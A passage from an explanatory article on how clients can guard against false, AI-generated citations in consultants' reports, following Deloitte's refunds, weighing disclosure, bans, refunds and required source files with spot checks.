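Requiring consultants to disclose AI use is the easiest remedy, but clients may soon learn very little from it. A survey by the Management Consultancies Association, whose members include the Big Four, found that 76% of its member firms use AI for research and information gathering, according to Raconteur. If most bidders declare that they use AI, the client still doesn't know which footnotes to check. Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University, says governments should assume that consultants use AI and specify in the contract which uses are acceptable.

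Some critics want less AI rather than more disclosure. Deborah O'Neill, the Australian senator, said clients should have the absence of AI "verified". The Independent's *NDP calls for artificial intelligence regulations* reports that Jim Dinn, who leads the New Democratic Party in Newfoundland and Labrador, wants strict rules and says solutions should come from "real people – full stop". A ban would be hard to enforce because the finished text seldom shows whether the author used a chatbot. It would also rule out uses that a client may want, such as the code analysis in Australia.

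Consultancies argue that their own staff provide the necessary checks. Tamzen Isaacson, the association's chief executive, says firms combine AI with human expertise to make sure the results are accurate. Deloitte Canada told The Canadian Press that it is responsible for the quality of its work and keeps changing how it uses AI. Shaun Cremins, an independent consultant, accepts that firms will use these tools but thinks their controls are too weak. He questions what clients are paying for if they are charged Big Four rates for unverified AI output.

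The risk of having to repay a client gives a firm a reason to check its report, but only if somebody is likely to find the errors. Deloitte repaid A$97,587 in Australia. Suppose checking every reference in a report costs A$15,000. A firm that cared only about avoiding a refund the size of Deloitte's would pay for the check only if it thought the chance of being caught was above about 15%. Errors also put the firm's reputation at risk, and possibly its professional standing. The Independent reports that the province's accounting body is investigating Deloitte over the health plan.

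A refund also comes too late to help anyone who has already relied on the report, and a client may have to negotiate for it. In March 2026, almost four months after Deloitte acknowledged the false citations, the province was still "reviewing options related to compensation".

Clients could instead require the source files along with the report. For each reference, the firm would supply the document or a saved copy of the web page, with the relevant passage marked. For each figure, it would supply the table or dataset and any calculation. If staff had used an AI agent, the firm would also supply the record of the agent's steps. Similarly, Robert Shepherd, who studies public management at Carleton University, wants governments to fact-check consultants' reports and make the firms prove that they did the research themselves.

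An experiment that Kuznetsov and colleagues cite suggests that such records would help. A language model looked for methodological faults that researchers had planted in AI-run studies. It was right 55% of the time when given only the paper, and 82% when also given the code and logs. The faults were in the analysis rather than the references, but a reviewer checking references in a finished PDF also can't see how the work was done.

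Copyright may prevent a firm from including paywalled articles in the source files it gives a client, and interview notes may be confidential. In those cases, the firm could show the client the document without handing over a copy. A careless firm could attach a real document that doesn't support the claim, so somebody would still have to read the marked passages.

The files would at least make spot checks much faster. The client could choose 50 references at random after delivery and open the marked page for each one. Because the firm couldn't know which 50 the client would choose, it would have to find a real source for every reference before delivering the report.
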